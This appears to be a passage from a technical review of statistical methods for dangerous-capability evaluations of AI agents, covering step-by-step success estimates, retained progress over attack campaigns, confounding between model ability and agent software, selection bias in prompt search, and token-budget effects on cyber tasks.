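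When some runs succeed, the method can give much steadier estimates than complete runs. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, an online analysis from 2024, illustrates this with two steps that each succeed one time in twenty. Complete runs provide little information about the second step because only 5% of them would reach it. Testing each step 100 times takes about as much effort as 100 complete runs but gives an estimate with 9.5 times lower variance.

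For steps the AI system never passed, Phuong and colleagues used a variant with expert help. Each time the system had to act, they sampled several messages and sorted them from most to least probable under the language model. A human expert picked the first message that seemed to make progress, and the run continued. Picking the message in position i counted as log₂(i × (i + 1)) bits of help, which corresponds to a success probability of 1 / (i × (i + 1)). This is 1/2 for the first message and 1/6 for the second. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole run gives the estimated probability of success.

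If this failed too, they used the probability that the language model assigned to a human-written solution. That is only a lower bound, because it covers one solution out of many.

### Comparison with complete runs

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on tasks that AI systems could complete often enough to measure directly. The ten tasks had two to eight steps each and involved file navigation, short programs, logic and arithmetic. GPT-4o attempted six of them and GPT-3.5 the other four. Each task had 100 complete runs and 100 runs per step. Runs of later steps began from the system's own successful attempts at the previous step.

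They scored the complete runs in two ways. Strict scoring required the correct answer at every step in the prescribed order, while outcome scoring required only a correct final answer. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Step-by-step estimate | 97.5% upper bound | Complete runs, strict | Complete runs, outcome | Expert method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities of freon | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
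| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci number | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Modifying a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |

Under strict scoring, the step-by-step estimates agreed well with the complete runs, and only one of the ten measured rates fell outside its interval. Under outcome scoring, all ten estimates were too low, and seven of the measured rates were above the upper end of the interval. Two of the seven were above it by less than two percentage points, which could be chance with 100 runs, but the misses for freon, the scavenger hunt and food sales are too large to be chance.

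Averaged over the ten tasks, the step-by-step estimate was 44%, the success rate under strict scoring was 46%, and the rate under outcome scoring was 58%. Most of the error therefore came from successful runs that did not follow the prescribed steps. These runs count as much as other successful runs in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker does not care how the AI system reached the goal.

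The online analysis describes how this happened. Sometimes an AI system could skip a step or guess its result, as in a puzzle with twelve possible answers. It could also find a method the evaluators had not foreseen. In one problem, it calculated in marathons per hour instead of the expected kilometres per hour. A system might also solve a step without submitting the answer in the required form.

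The one miss under strict scoring had a different cause. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first step of the program-modification task, and their solutions were poor, which made the second step harder. Repeating the second step from a human-written solution raised the estimate from 0.1% to 4.3%. The true rate was about 1%, so the choice of starting point can bias the estimate in either direction.

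The expert method did far worse, with an average estimate of 3%. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its scoring formula, which never gives a step more than a 50% chance, even if every sampled message would have worked. The doubling task has eight trivial steps, and a 50% chance at each gives 0.4% overall, which matches the reported estimate. Højmark and colleagues also excluded failed expert runs from the averages, which should have raised the estimates.

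For the Expert Completion Ratio, the researchers' proposed replacement, the expert counts how many of the sampled messages make progress. Its estimates averaged 41%, much closer to the complete runs but still too low. The researchers used only three expert runs per task in this comparison. They also assumed that a message without visible progress never leads to a solution, which becomes less plausible as AI systems get better at correcting mistakes.

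None of the ten tasks tests the methods at the very low success probabilities where evaluators need them most. Outcome success rates ranged from 3% to 96%, whereas "Implement paper" had no successes at any step. The comparison shows that the product can miss successful routes, but not how large the error would be for a probability near 1 in 2,700.

### Later work on steps and whole tasks

Both papers studied AI systems that are now several generations old. Some of the same researchers have since turned to trends across systems. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict an agent's benchmark scores from information such as its release date or training computation.

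Højmark and colleagues also recommended borrowing methods from the study of rare events in physics and engineering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts one such technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, to language models. Like the milestone method, splitting divides a rare event into a series of more likely stages. But the paper estimates the probability of individual rare events from a language model's internal activity, which is a very different task from estimating whether an agent can complete an attack.

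Evaluators can also record milestones during complete runs instead of starting from prepared states. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses results from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with the steps grouped into nine milestones. The five runs were independent and had budgets of up to 100 million tokens. This approach shows how far an AI system gets from states it reached itself, but it gives up the statistical advantage of multiplying step-by-step estimates. If all five runs failed to complete the attack, the upper bound on the probability of success would be 52% at 97.5% confidence.

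Newer results confirm that step scores can overestimate or underestimate success on complete runs. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested AI systems on programming tasks in scientific imaging. In 22 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had a sound plan but its individual functions failed their tests. It still completed the task in 8 of them, because error messages during the complete run helped it find and fix its mistakes. Multiplying the component test scores would have given an estimated chance of success of zero in these cases.

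On AstaBench, a set of research tasks, the gap is in the opposite direction. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) cites results in which agents completed up to about 70% of the steps on average but no more than 3% of whole tasks. An average across steps can obscure the steps with low success rates, which limit the product of all the steps' rates. If four of eight steps succeed 95% of the time and the other four 45%, the average is 70% but the product is about 3%.

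Step-by-step estimates are most trustworthy when every step is alike. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The researchers gave every agent the same strategy, so each position had one known correct move. Before the full run, they estimated the error rate from a random sample of positions and found that it barely changed as they added disks. An attacker's route through a computer network has none of this regularity, so step-by-step estimates are less trustworthy there.

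### Attempts that keep their progress

A bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to one complete run, but someone with access to an AI system can keep trying. In hierarchical estimates of success within k attempts, each attempt starts from scratch. In practice, a failure may undo only the latest step. Stolen passwords may still work after the next step fails, and a half-finished program stays on the disk.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse this with a campaign, a series of attempts at one task. An attempt here means one try at one step. Under full reset, any failure sends the AI system back to the beginning, so it needs k successes in a row. Under full retention, it keeps every step it has passed, so k successes in total are enough. If each step has success probability p, the chance of completing the task within B attempts is approximately

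full reset: B × p^k

full retention: (B × p)^k / k!

as long as these risks are small. The difference becomes enormous as B grows. With four steps, a 5% chance at each and 100 attempts, exact calculation gives a completion probability of about 0.06% under full reset and 74% under full retention.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then reanalyse the "Implement paper" record to calculate how many attempts an AI system could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The calculation assumes that the evaluators fixed the ten runs per step in advance and that the runs were independent.

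If forty failures have a probability of at least 2.5%, the product of the four success rates is at most about 1 in 16,600. It reaches this maximum when all four rates equal 1 − 40^(−1/40), or 8.8%. This confidence bound is lower than Phuong and colleagues' bound of 1 in 2,700, but theirs is a credible bound based on uniform priors.

Under full reset, four consecutive successes could end at any attempt from the fourth onwards, so B attempts give B − 3 possible endings. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − 3) / 16,600, which stays just below 1% up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation that accounts more precisely for overlaps between these possibilities raises the limit to 185 attempts.

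Under full retention, the same forty failures support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts. At a success rate of 8.8% per step, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts, 1.2% in 11, and above 99.9% in 169. The evaluation record is identical in both cases, so whether 169 attempts are very unlikely or almost certain to succeed depends on how much progress a failure erases.

In larger campaigns, retained progress can make a useful bound impractical to obtain. To bound the risk at 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-step task, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures under full reset but 16 million under full retention.

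Many real tasks lie between these extremes, with some points at which progress is saved. The longest stretch between such points is the main obstacle, because the AI system must complete it without a failure. When the overall risk is small, the most efficient evaluation divides nearly all its runs equally among the steps of stretches that the campaign would rarely complete. Stretches that it would almost certainly complete need hardly any runs. Evaluators therefore have to decide which kind of campaign they are worried about before they allocate their runs.

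### The transport assumption

These limits apply to real use only if the success rates from prepared starting points carry over, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. At every point in a real campaign, the chance of passing the next step must be no higher than the rate for that step in the evaluation, regardless of what has happened before, including anything the AI system remembers or its user has told it. The campaign must also follow the assumed structure, with no shortcuts or alternative routes, and no progress kept after a failure when the rule requires it to be lost.

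The evaluation data cannot test this, because every run begins from a prepared state with no earlier attempts. The data don't cover the states that the AI system would create for itself, or a fifth attempt that benefits from the previous four. More runs from the same starting points would tighten the bound without reducing this uncertainty.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can give the wrong probability of completing a campaign, even if each rate is right on average. Suppose every step in a campaign succeeds if one hidden condition holds, such as the agent's software working on the target network, and fails otherwise. If the condition holds with probability r, each step tested separately has a success rate of r. Multiplying the rates for two steps gives r², but the true probability of completing both is r, because success at one guarantees success at the other.

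For the "Implement paper" record, this possibility removes the entire benefit of multiplying the step estimates. If each of the forty runs had its own chance r of meeting the hidden condition, forty failures would rule out only values of r above 8.8%. That limit is almost 1,500 times the 1 in 16,600 for a complete run with independent steps. Both statistical models can reproduce forty failures, so no posterior predictive check on that record could distinguish between them.

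Complete runs could partly test the transport assumption. Evaluators could take the runs that reached a given step unaided and compare the share that passed it with the success rate from the prepared state. A higher share in the complete runs would count against the assumption. But this needs runs that get past the early steps, and the Gemini systems failed even the first step of "Implement paper" in all ten tries. Evaluators could use an easier task or a stronger AI system instead, but they would then have to assume that the result carries over to the case they care about.

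## Why a change of elicitation procedure undermines the check

A posterior predictive check tests a statistical model against results that evaluators gathered with one elicitation procedure. The risk depends on what a capable user could get from the AI system with different prompts, better tools or further training. Passing the check is no evidence about that, because the replicated data all simulate the original procedure. Evaluators can't use these data to test whether the model carries over to another procedure, just as they can't use them to test the transport assumption for campaigns.

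Suppose procedure A, a plain prompt with basic tools, gives 20 successes in 100 runs. A model with a single success rate and a uniform prior, fitted to these runs, predicts roughly 10 to 32 successes in another 100 runs, with 95% probability. The evaluators then switch to procedure B, which adds better agent software, and record 45 successes. Under the model fitted to A, the probability of 45 or more successes is about 1 in 9,000.

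Those runs would be strong evidence against the fit if they had used procedure A, but they used procedure B, and A's data don't determine how well B works. To check the fit for A, the evaluators would have to run A another 100 times. Even if the fit passed that check, with 23 successes, it would still be useless for predicting how well B works.

The change of elicitation procedure broke exchangeability. Results are exchangeable if their labels carry no information, so that one group can stand in for another. Two sets of runs under procedure A can be exchangeable, but a set under A and a set under B are not, because the label helps to predict success. Pooling them anyway gives 65 successes in 200 runs and a 95% interval for the success rate of 26% to 39%, which contains neither set's observed rate. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that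 doesn't state its elicitation procedure is really a claim about a testing configuration.

A hierarchical model can give each procedure its own effect, but its prediction for a new procedure depends on how much those effects vary. The move from 20% to 45% is a shift of 1.19 in log-odds. If shifts between procedures have a standard deviation of 1.19, the success rate under an untried procedure could be anywhere from about 2% to 72%. A's runs can't narrow this range, because they all used the same procedure.

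### Uniform shifts and newly solvable tasks

An item response model can include the procedure explicitly:

logit(p_mkt) = a_m + e_k + g_kt − d_t

Here p_mkt is the probability that AI system m succeeds at task t under procedure k, a_m is the system's ability, and d_t is the task's difficulty. The procedure effect e_k changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. The procedure × task effect g_kt adds a further change specific to task t, such as the benefit of a debugger on the few tasks that need one.

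The totals for A and B don't show which of the two effects changed. Suppose the 100 runs cover five easier and five harder tasks, with ten runs per task. The table gives two ways to reach 45 successes.

| Tasks | Procedure A | B as a uniform shift | B with newly solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five easier tasks, 50 runs | 18 | 37 | 18 |
| Five harder tasks, 50 runs | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| All tasks, 100 runs | 20 | 45 | 45 |

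A single success rate would not fit A's results here, but a separate rate for each group would, and that model would still predict about 20 successes in another 100 runs under A. Evaluators can distinguish the two versions of B by adding one common shift to A's fit, simulating results for each group, and comparing them with the real results. About eight successes on the harder tasks would be consistent with a uniform shift, but 27 would not. This difference matters a great deal if the harder tasks are the ones that would cause the most harm.

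The comparison has to use log-odds, because equal shifts in log-odds look unequal in percentages. In the uniform case, success rises from 36% to 74% on the easier tasks and only from 4% to 16% on the harder ones, although both groups shift by about 1.6 in log-odds. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar illusion in METR's data. For tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, success rose by 6 percentage points a year among systems released before September 2024 and by 37 among later ones, which looks like a special gain on harder tasks. A statistical model with one rising ability and fixed task difficulties predicted 39 points a year for the later systems. It fell well short only on tasks over four hours, where it predicted 13 points a year and the actual rise was 21.

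Evaluators shouldn't use A's results to sort the tasks into easier and harder. Tasks that failed under A by bad luck would land in the harder group and then seem to improve under B, even if B made no difference. Sorting by earlier runs or human difficulty ratings avoids this. Each task also needs several runs under each procedure, because a real procedure × task effect can't be told apart from luck with only one.

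These task-specific effects may be large. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted a more detailed formula of this kind to nine agent benchmarks. They estimated an 84% probability that the effect of agent software varies more from task to task than the differences between AI systems do. Changing the software could therefore change which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score.

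### When ability and procedure cannot be told apart

Developers often release a new AI system together with new agent software. Suppose the old system scores 20% with the old software and the new system scores 45% with the new software. The data determine only the sum of the system's ability and the software's effect for each pair. Adding any number to the new system's ability and subtracting it from the new software's effect leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

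Statisticians call this confounding. The usual checks cannot detect it, because every way of dividing the 1.19 between system and software produces the same replicated data and the same held-out predictions for these pairs. A Bayesian fit will still divide the improvement, but the division comes from the prior. If abilities have prior variance σ_a² and procedure effects have prior variance σ_e², with independent normal priors, the fit assigns a share σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_e²) of the improvement to the system. With equal variances that share is half, no matter how many runs are added.

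Meng and colleagues also found this problem in METR's data. When they limited the results on the hardest tasks to one kind of agent software used both before and after September 2024, only one newer system remained. They then turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that AI systems answer without agent software. Newer systems did better on the hard problems than their results on easier ones predicted, by about 0.40 in log-odds, or roughly 25% solved instead of 18%. This comparison avoids the confounding, but it covers only short contest problems. The interval for the difference also included zero when they resampled whole families of systems, because there were only eleven families.

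In extreme cases, the software around an AI system can account for nearly all of its score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents extract trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard agent software handled retries, duplicates and submission by itself, and the scoring checked the form of the answer more than its content. A script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for two leading AI systems. When the researchers left those decisions to the AI systems and graded the data against the true records, eight systems scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. Cyber evaluations can also credit a model with what its software did. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, report that a very small language model found all nine planted weaknesses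 when it ran inside a hand-built pipeline. Without the hand-built parts, it found none by the same crash test.

Even for a single AI system, ability has no zero point until someone defines one. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, show that when phrasing shifts the score, ability is unidentifiable without an assumption about those shifts. They assume that the shifts average zero over natural ways of phrasing the question. This is reasonable for ordinary users, whose phrasing varies widely. It suits a dangerous-capability evaluation less well, because an attacker searches for a phrasing that works rather than picking one at random.

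### The same problem in educational testing

Exam designers have studied this under the name of measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives Meredith's 1993 definition, which can be written as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is a test result, ξ is ability, g is the group a person belongs to, and F is the distribution of results. Once ability is known, the group should make no further difference. If it does, comparing the scores of two groups is not a valid comparison of their abilities.

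A violation on a single question is called differential item functioning. For example, a question might become ambiguous in translation, so candidates who read the translation do worse than equally able candidates who read the original. The procedure × task effect is the same thing, with elicitation procedures in place of languages.

The classical test matches candidates on ability, usually by their scores on the rest of the exam, and then compares their answers to one question. It works if a change such as translation leaves most questions unaffected. If translation made every question equally harder, the shift would look like lower ability and the test would detect nothing. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that matching is ill-defined for language models tested in several languages, because the language affects their overall performance. New agent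 software causes the same problem for matching.

Unlike exam designers, AI evaluators can test the same system under both procedures without it remembering the first attempt, so its ability is matched automatically. Fine-tuning is the exception. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already accessible behaviour more likely from training that expands what a system can do. In the second case a_m has changed, and it makes more sense to treat the fine-tuned version as a new system.

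### What crossed designs can separate

Evaluators can fix the confounding with a crossed design, which tests several AI systems under several procedures. Suppose they also run the old system with the new software and get 35%. The software then accounts for 0.77 of the 1.19, and the new system for the other 0.42. If the effects add, the new system should score about 28% with the old software.

Running that fourth combination tests whether they do. A result near 28% would support the formula. A result of 45% would mean that the new software helps the old system but not the new one, so the formula would need a system × procedure term. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a complete design of this kind, varying the language model and the agent software independently on a fixed set of tasks.

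Evaluators don't have to run every combination of system and procedure to separate their effects. Hardy and colleagues prove that a chain of shared tests linking all the systems and procedures is enough if the effects are additive. To check that they are additive, evaluators need a closed loop of tests, such as the four combinations above.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the effects of the language model and the agent software add up. It gave each model and each kind of agent software its own ability, then predicted results for pairs left out of the fit. On one software-repair benchmark, the predictions ranked a random success above a random failure 93% of the time. The figure was 95% for a fit to all the data, including the held-out results, and 85% for predictions based only on each task's average success rate.

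However, this measure tests only the ranking of predictions. If every predicted probability were far too low, the result would be the same, so it doesn't establish that the probabilities are accurate enough for a risk estimate. The method also can't predict results for software missing from its data, which matters if an attacker builds their own. Ge and colleagues caution that the effects may no longer be additive as developers train AI systems together with specialised software.

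Adding more tasks is no substitute for testing more procedures. Hardy and colleagues calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks AI systems independently of their software. With unlimited tasks, this reliability rises only to

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA² / n_a)

where σ_M² is the variance of ability between systems, σ_MA² is the variance of the system × software effects, and n_a is the number of kinds of software tested. For one benchmark of web tasks, unlimited tasks would raise it from 0.148 to only 0.153. The same benchmarks ranked fixed pairs of system and software very reliably, at 0.935 or above, so the low figure is not due to random runs.

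A missing combination of system and software may also be impossible to add later. Meng and colleagues note that their comparison can't be repeated on a new benchmark, because providers no longer serve the leading systems from before September 2024. Evaluators who want to separate the effect of ability from the effect of software have to run the old system with the new software while both are still available.

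### The best of ten prompts

If evaluators test many procedures and report only the best result, the reported success rate will tend to be too high. Suppose they try ten prompts with 20 runs each, and all ten have a true success rate of 30%. The best observed rate will average about 46% by chance, and in 70% of such searches at least one prompt will reach 45%.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this error. If the candidates' true rates have standard deviation s and their measurement errors have standard deviation e, the best of K candidates is overstated on average by

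κ_K × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. For ten prompts κ is 1.54. With identical prompts s is zero, and e is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or 10.2 percentage points, so the formula gives an error of about 16 points, in agreement with the 46%.

Selecting the best-scoring prompt is still worthwhile if the prompts really differ. With s at 5 points, the winner would show about 48% and have a true rate of about 33%. That prompt would be better than the average one, but most of its measured lead would be due to chance.

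A posterior predictive check of the winning prompt alone would show no misfit, because 9 successes in 20 runs exactly match a rate of 45%. Evaluators have to simulate the whole search instead, generating results for all ten prompts and keeping the best. If all ten share a success rate of 30%, the best score is typically about 46%.

Stopping when the scores look good causes a similar error. Suppose the evaluators keep writing prompts, all with a true success rate of 30%, until one succeeds in at least 9 of 20 runs. On average, this takes about nine prompts, and the last one scores 48%. A developer who hopes to show that a system is safe could make the opposite mistake by repeating a 20-run test until it gives no more than three successes. This also takes about nine tries on average, and the reported rate is then at most 15%.

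### Errors in opposite directions

The same evaluation can overstate the chosen procedure's true rate, because the procedure was selected for its high score, and understate what a better procedure would reach, because the elicitation was weak. Suppose the best of ten prompts scores 46% but has a true rate of 30%, while an attacker with better agent software could reach 60%. The reported figure is then 16 points above the prompt's true rate and 14 points below what the attacker could reach.

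Correcting only the selection error would lower the estimate to 30%, further from the attacker's 60%. Evaluators should still correct it, because nobody knows whether it cancels out the effect of the attacker's different elicitation procedure. But the corrected estimate applies only to the evaluators' own procedure, so they should not present it as an upper limit on danger.

Reducing one error can also increase the other. A wider search is more likely to find a strong procedure, but if it covered a hundred prompts instead of ten, and each still had a true success rate of 30%, the best would score about 57%. A wider search therefore requires a more careful final measurement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers exceeding an attacker's probable effort to err on the safe side, but suspects that this is too conservative and a poor use of effort.

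### Fresh runs and separate tasks

The simplest way to correct for selection is to choose one procedure, run it again, and report only the new runs. This removes the bias from selection but not the noise. With 100 new runs and a true rate of 30%, the estimate would still typically have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) similarly found that correcting leaderboard scores for selection reduces inflation but leaves nearly tied systems hard to rank.

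Fresh runs on the same tasks remove the effect of lucky runs, but not the effect of tuning the procedure to those tasks. A hint that helps only on those tasks will help again on the next run, so evaluators also need test tasks separate from the development tasks. Such tuning may still be relevant to an attacker with one fixed target, who can tune a procedure to that target in the same way.

To measure the effect of repeated tuning, Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions over several rounds and keep each version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Comparing the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average error in the reported gain, although single estimates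 were still off by about 6 points.

More cautious rules for accepting a new version of the instructions, including one that required each winner to be confirmed on the other half of the questions, did not produce better instructions overall. Separate test questions therefore make the score less inflated but do not make the elicitation stronger. They also lose this benefit when evaluators look at the test results and go back to tuning, because they are then using the test set as a development set.

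*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate method. The paper distinguishes the score of the prompt that happened to win from the performance expected on new tasks after repeating the whole search with the same budget. The expected performance is closer to the risk question because an attacker would carry out their own search. The method freezes a shortlist of candidate prompts and repeatedly splits a separate set of tasks, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. Its statistical guarantee takes the completed search and the shortlist as given, so it doesn't cover a better prompt that another search might have found.

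When the decision to stop testing depends on the results, evaluators can repair the check by fixing the number of prompts and runs in advance or by simulating the stopping rule as part of the check. A fixed budget prevents them from ending on a lucky result, but the search may still end just before a prompt that would have worked.

Adding the old runs to the new ones reintroduces the selection error. If the winning prompt scored 46% in its 20 selection runs and 30% in 20 fresh ones, the combined figure would be 38%, which keeps half the error. The old results are useful if the evaluators keep all of them, including those of the losing prompts. A hierarchical model fitted to all ten prompts would then lower the winner's estimate towards 30%. In Hu and Tang's data with 16 questions, a correction of this kind reduced the winners' average error from 5.0 points to 0.6.

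The statistical model treats the evaluation prompts as exchangeable draws from one population. An attacker's procedure is unlikely to produce prompts from that same population, because the attacker may have different tools, more time, and a reason to keep looking after the evaluators have stopped.

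## Experiments that vary the elicitation procedure

Evaluators can measure the effect of an elicitation procedure by testing one AI system on the same tasks under two procedures. The distribution of the gain across tasks matters as well as the average, because a uniform shift in log-odds is much easier to generalize to similar tasks than a gain that comes from a few newly solvable ones. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, a larger budget would give a higher figure.

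### Agent software

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own agent software with two commercial products that Anthropic and OpenAI optimised for their own systems. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex on its revised task suite. It already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the system acts and reads the result, and for GPT-5 with Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and executes the one that other copies of the system rate highest.

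METR fitted its usual logistic curve to each set of runs and compared the resulting time horizons by bootstrap. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resampled data sets, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. These shares indicate which procedure is more likely to give the longer time horizon, but they don't measure the size of the difference. Two equally good procedures would give a share near 50%, but if the estimates are noisy, the same share is compatible with a sizeable difference in either direction.

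Setups with similar horizons can also differ on particular tasks. METR looked for tasks on which the commercial software did much worse and read the records of those runs. Some failures came from a scoring fault that rejected correct answers containing extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. Other failures were real, including several runs of a task with a limited number of queries in which Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results. Comparing success rates task by task, rather than horizons, would show how common such differences are.

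The gain from a larger token budget seems to have levelled off in this case. METR had given Claude Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per run, and its results with Claude Code were still improving near that limit. A rerun with 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon. The effect of the agent software may also depend on the AI system. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

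A LessWrong critique of METR's suite, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, had overlooked this experiment, and its writer later called the result "really surprising". METR's explanation is that people mostly use the commercial products interactively and check the work, whereas its tasks run without human input. GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a nonexistent user. An attacker who supervised the system could therefore benefit more from these products than METR's comparison suggests.

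Earlier results showed much larger effects. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares the best agents on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, with the strongest language models in a simple ReAct loop. The gap was widest in late 2024, when better agent software raised average success by almost 40%, and has since narrowed. AISI can't say whether agent software now matters less or the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference. The comparison also uses the best agent available at each date, so the agent and the ReAct loop don't always run the same language model. METR's January 2026 revision has a similar problem because it changed the tasks and the evaluation infrastructure together for 14 systems.

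### Token budgets in cyber tests

Larger token budgets have had a clearer effect on cyber tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private tasks with unusually high limits for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only once the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60, so many attackers could afford them.

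AISI warns that its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely. In the 71-task suite that AISI analysed later, 8% would be about six tasks, which gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 17% for the share of similar tasks that need the larger budget. Some of the six may also be tasks that a system would occasionally solve with fewer tokens but happened not to.

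*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers ten systems on those 71 tasks, with five runs per task. It calculates the success rate at every budget from the same runs. If κ_i is the number of tokens that run i had used when it first succeeded, the success rate at budget t is the share of all N runs that had succeeded by then:

S(t) = (number of runs with κ_i ≤ t) / N

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison, in which evaluators impose lower budgets on completed runs. This removes chance differences between separate sets of runs, but it assumes the system would have behaved the same way under a smaller budget. METR's agents receive messages about how many tokens they have left, so they might hurry when the budget is small.

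The AISI study counts a curve as still rising if its slope at the largest budget is at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens:

slope = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

On the cyber tasks, all ten systems' curves were still rising at 50 million tokens, but the threshold for counting a curve as rising is very low. Two successes in the second half of the budget, out of 355 runs per system, are enough to exceed it. A flat curve can also be weak evidence that success has levelled off. The study used only 12 problems from FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, so each curve there has 60 runs. If none of the 60 succeeded in the second half of the budget, the 95% upper bound on the true share of runs that succeed in that half is still 4.9%, even if all the runs are independent.

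A larger token budget also helps mainly on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for each task with the fewest tokens any system used to solve it. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the number of tokens grows as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The 32-step attack in The Last Ones would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no system completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In the item response formula, the link between task length and the benefit of a larger budget is an interaction between procedure and task. Evaluators can partly predict it, unlike most such interactions, because they can estimate a task's length before they run it.

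AISI also fitted time horizons at different token budgets, using a penalised logistic curve. For the leading systems, the 80% horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour estimate needs checking because AISI elsewhere gives the longest task in this suite as 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is an extrapolation. METR has found that a penalty in the fit can distort horizons near the edge of a suite's range of task lengths.

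The token budget also affects the trend, because a larger budget helps newer systems more than older ones. Among systems released in the past year, horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower budget, and growth 60% faster than that would mean a doubling every 2.9 months. METR's doubling time held up under reanalysis, but refitting results from a single budget could not have revealed the budget's effect on the trend.

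These findings may not extend to other kinds of work. In *Beyond Success Rate*, success on Cybench, a set of attack tasks, rose with the budget, but very unevenly. On a set of defensive investigations, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement. If this difference holds more widely, tests with small budgets would understate AI's help to attackers more than its help to defenders.

### Repeated submissions and answer selection

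The AISI study also tested six systems on five benchmarks outside cyber security. Each system could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the answer had been received. The table gives average gains in percentage points, with the spread across systems after the ± sign.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
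|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The budget column compares the upper end of typical published budgets with the study's cap of 5 to 30 million tokens. The submissions column compares the first answer in a run with the best one. The last column compares one long run with ten short runs that have the same total budget, and counts the ten as a success if at least one succeeds. The gains overlap, so they can't be added.

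A flat budget curve doesn't mean that elicitation is complete. On SWE-Bench Pro, doubling the tokens made almost no difference, but allowing more than one submission raised success by 14 points. The flatness also depends on the study's stopping rule, which ended a run when a system submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of the runs on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, so few runs reached their token limit. A different prompt that kept the systems from repeating their answers might have made the extra tokens useful.

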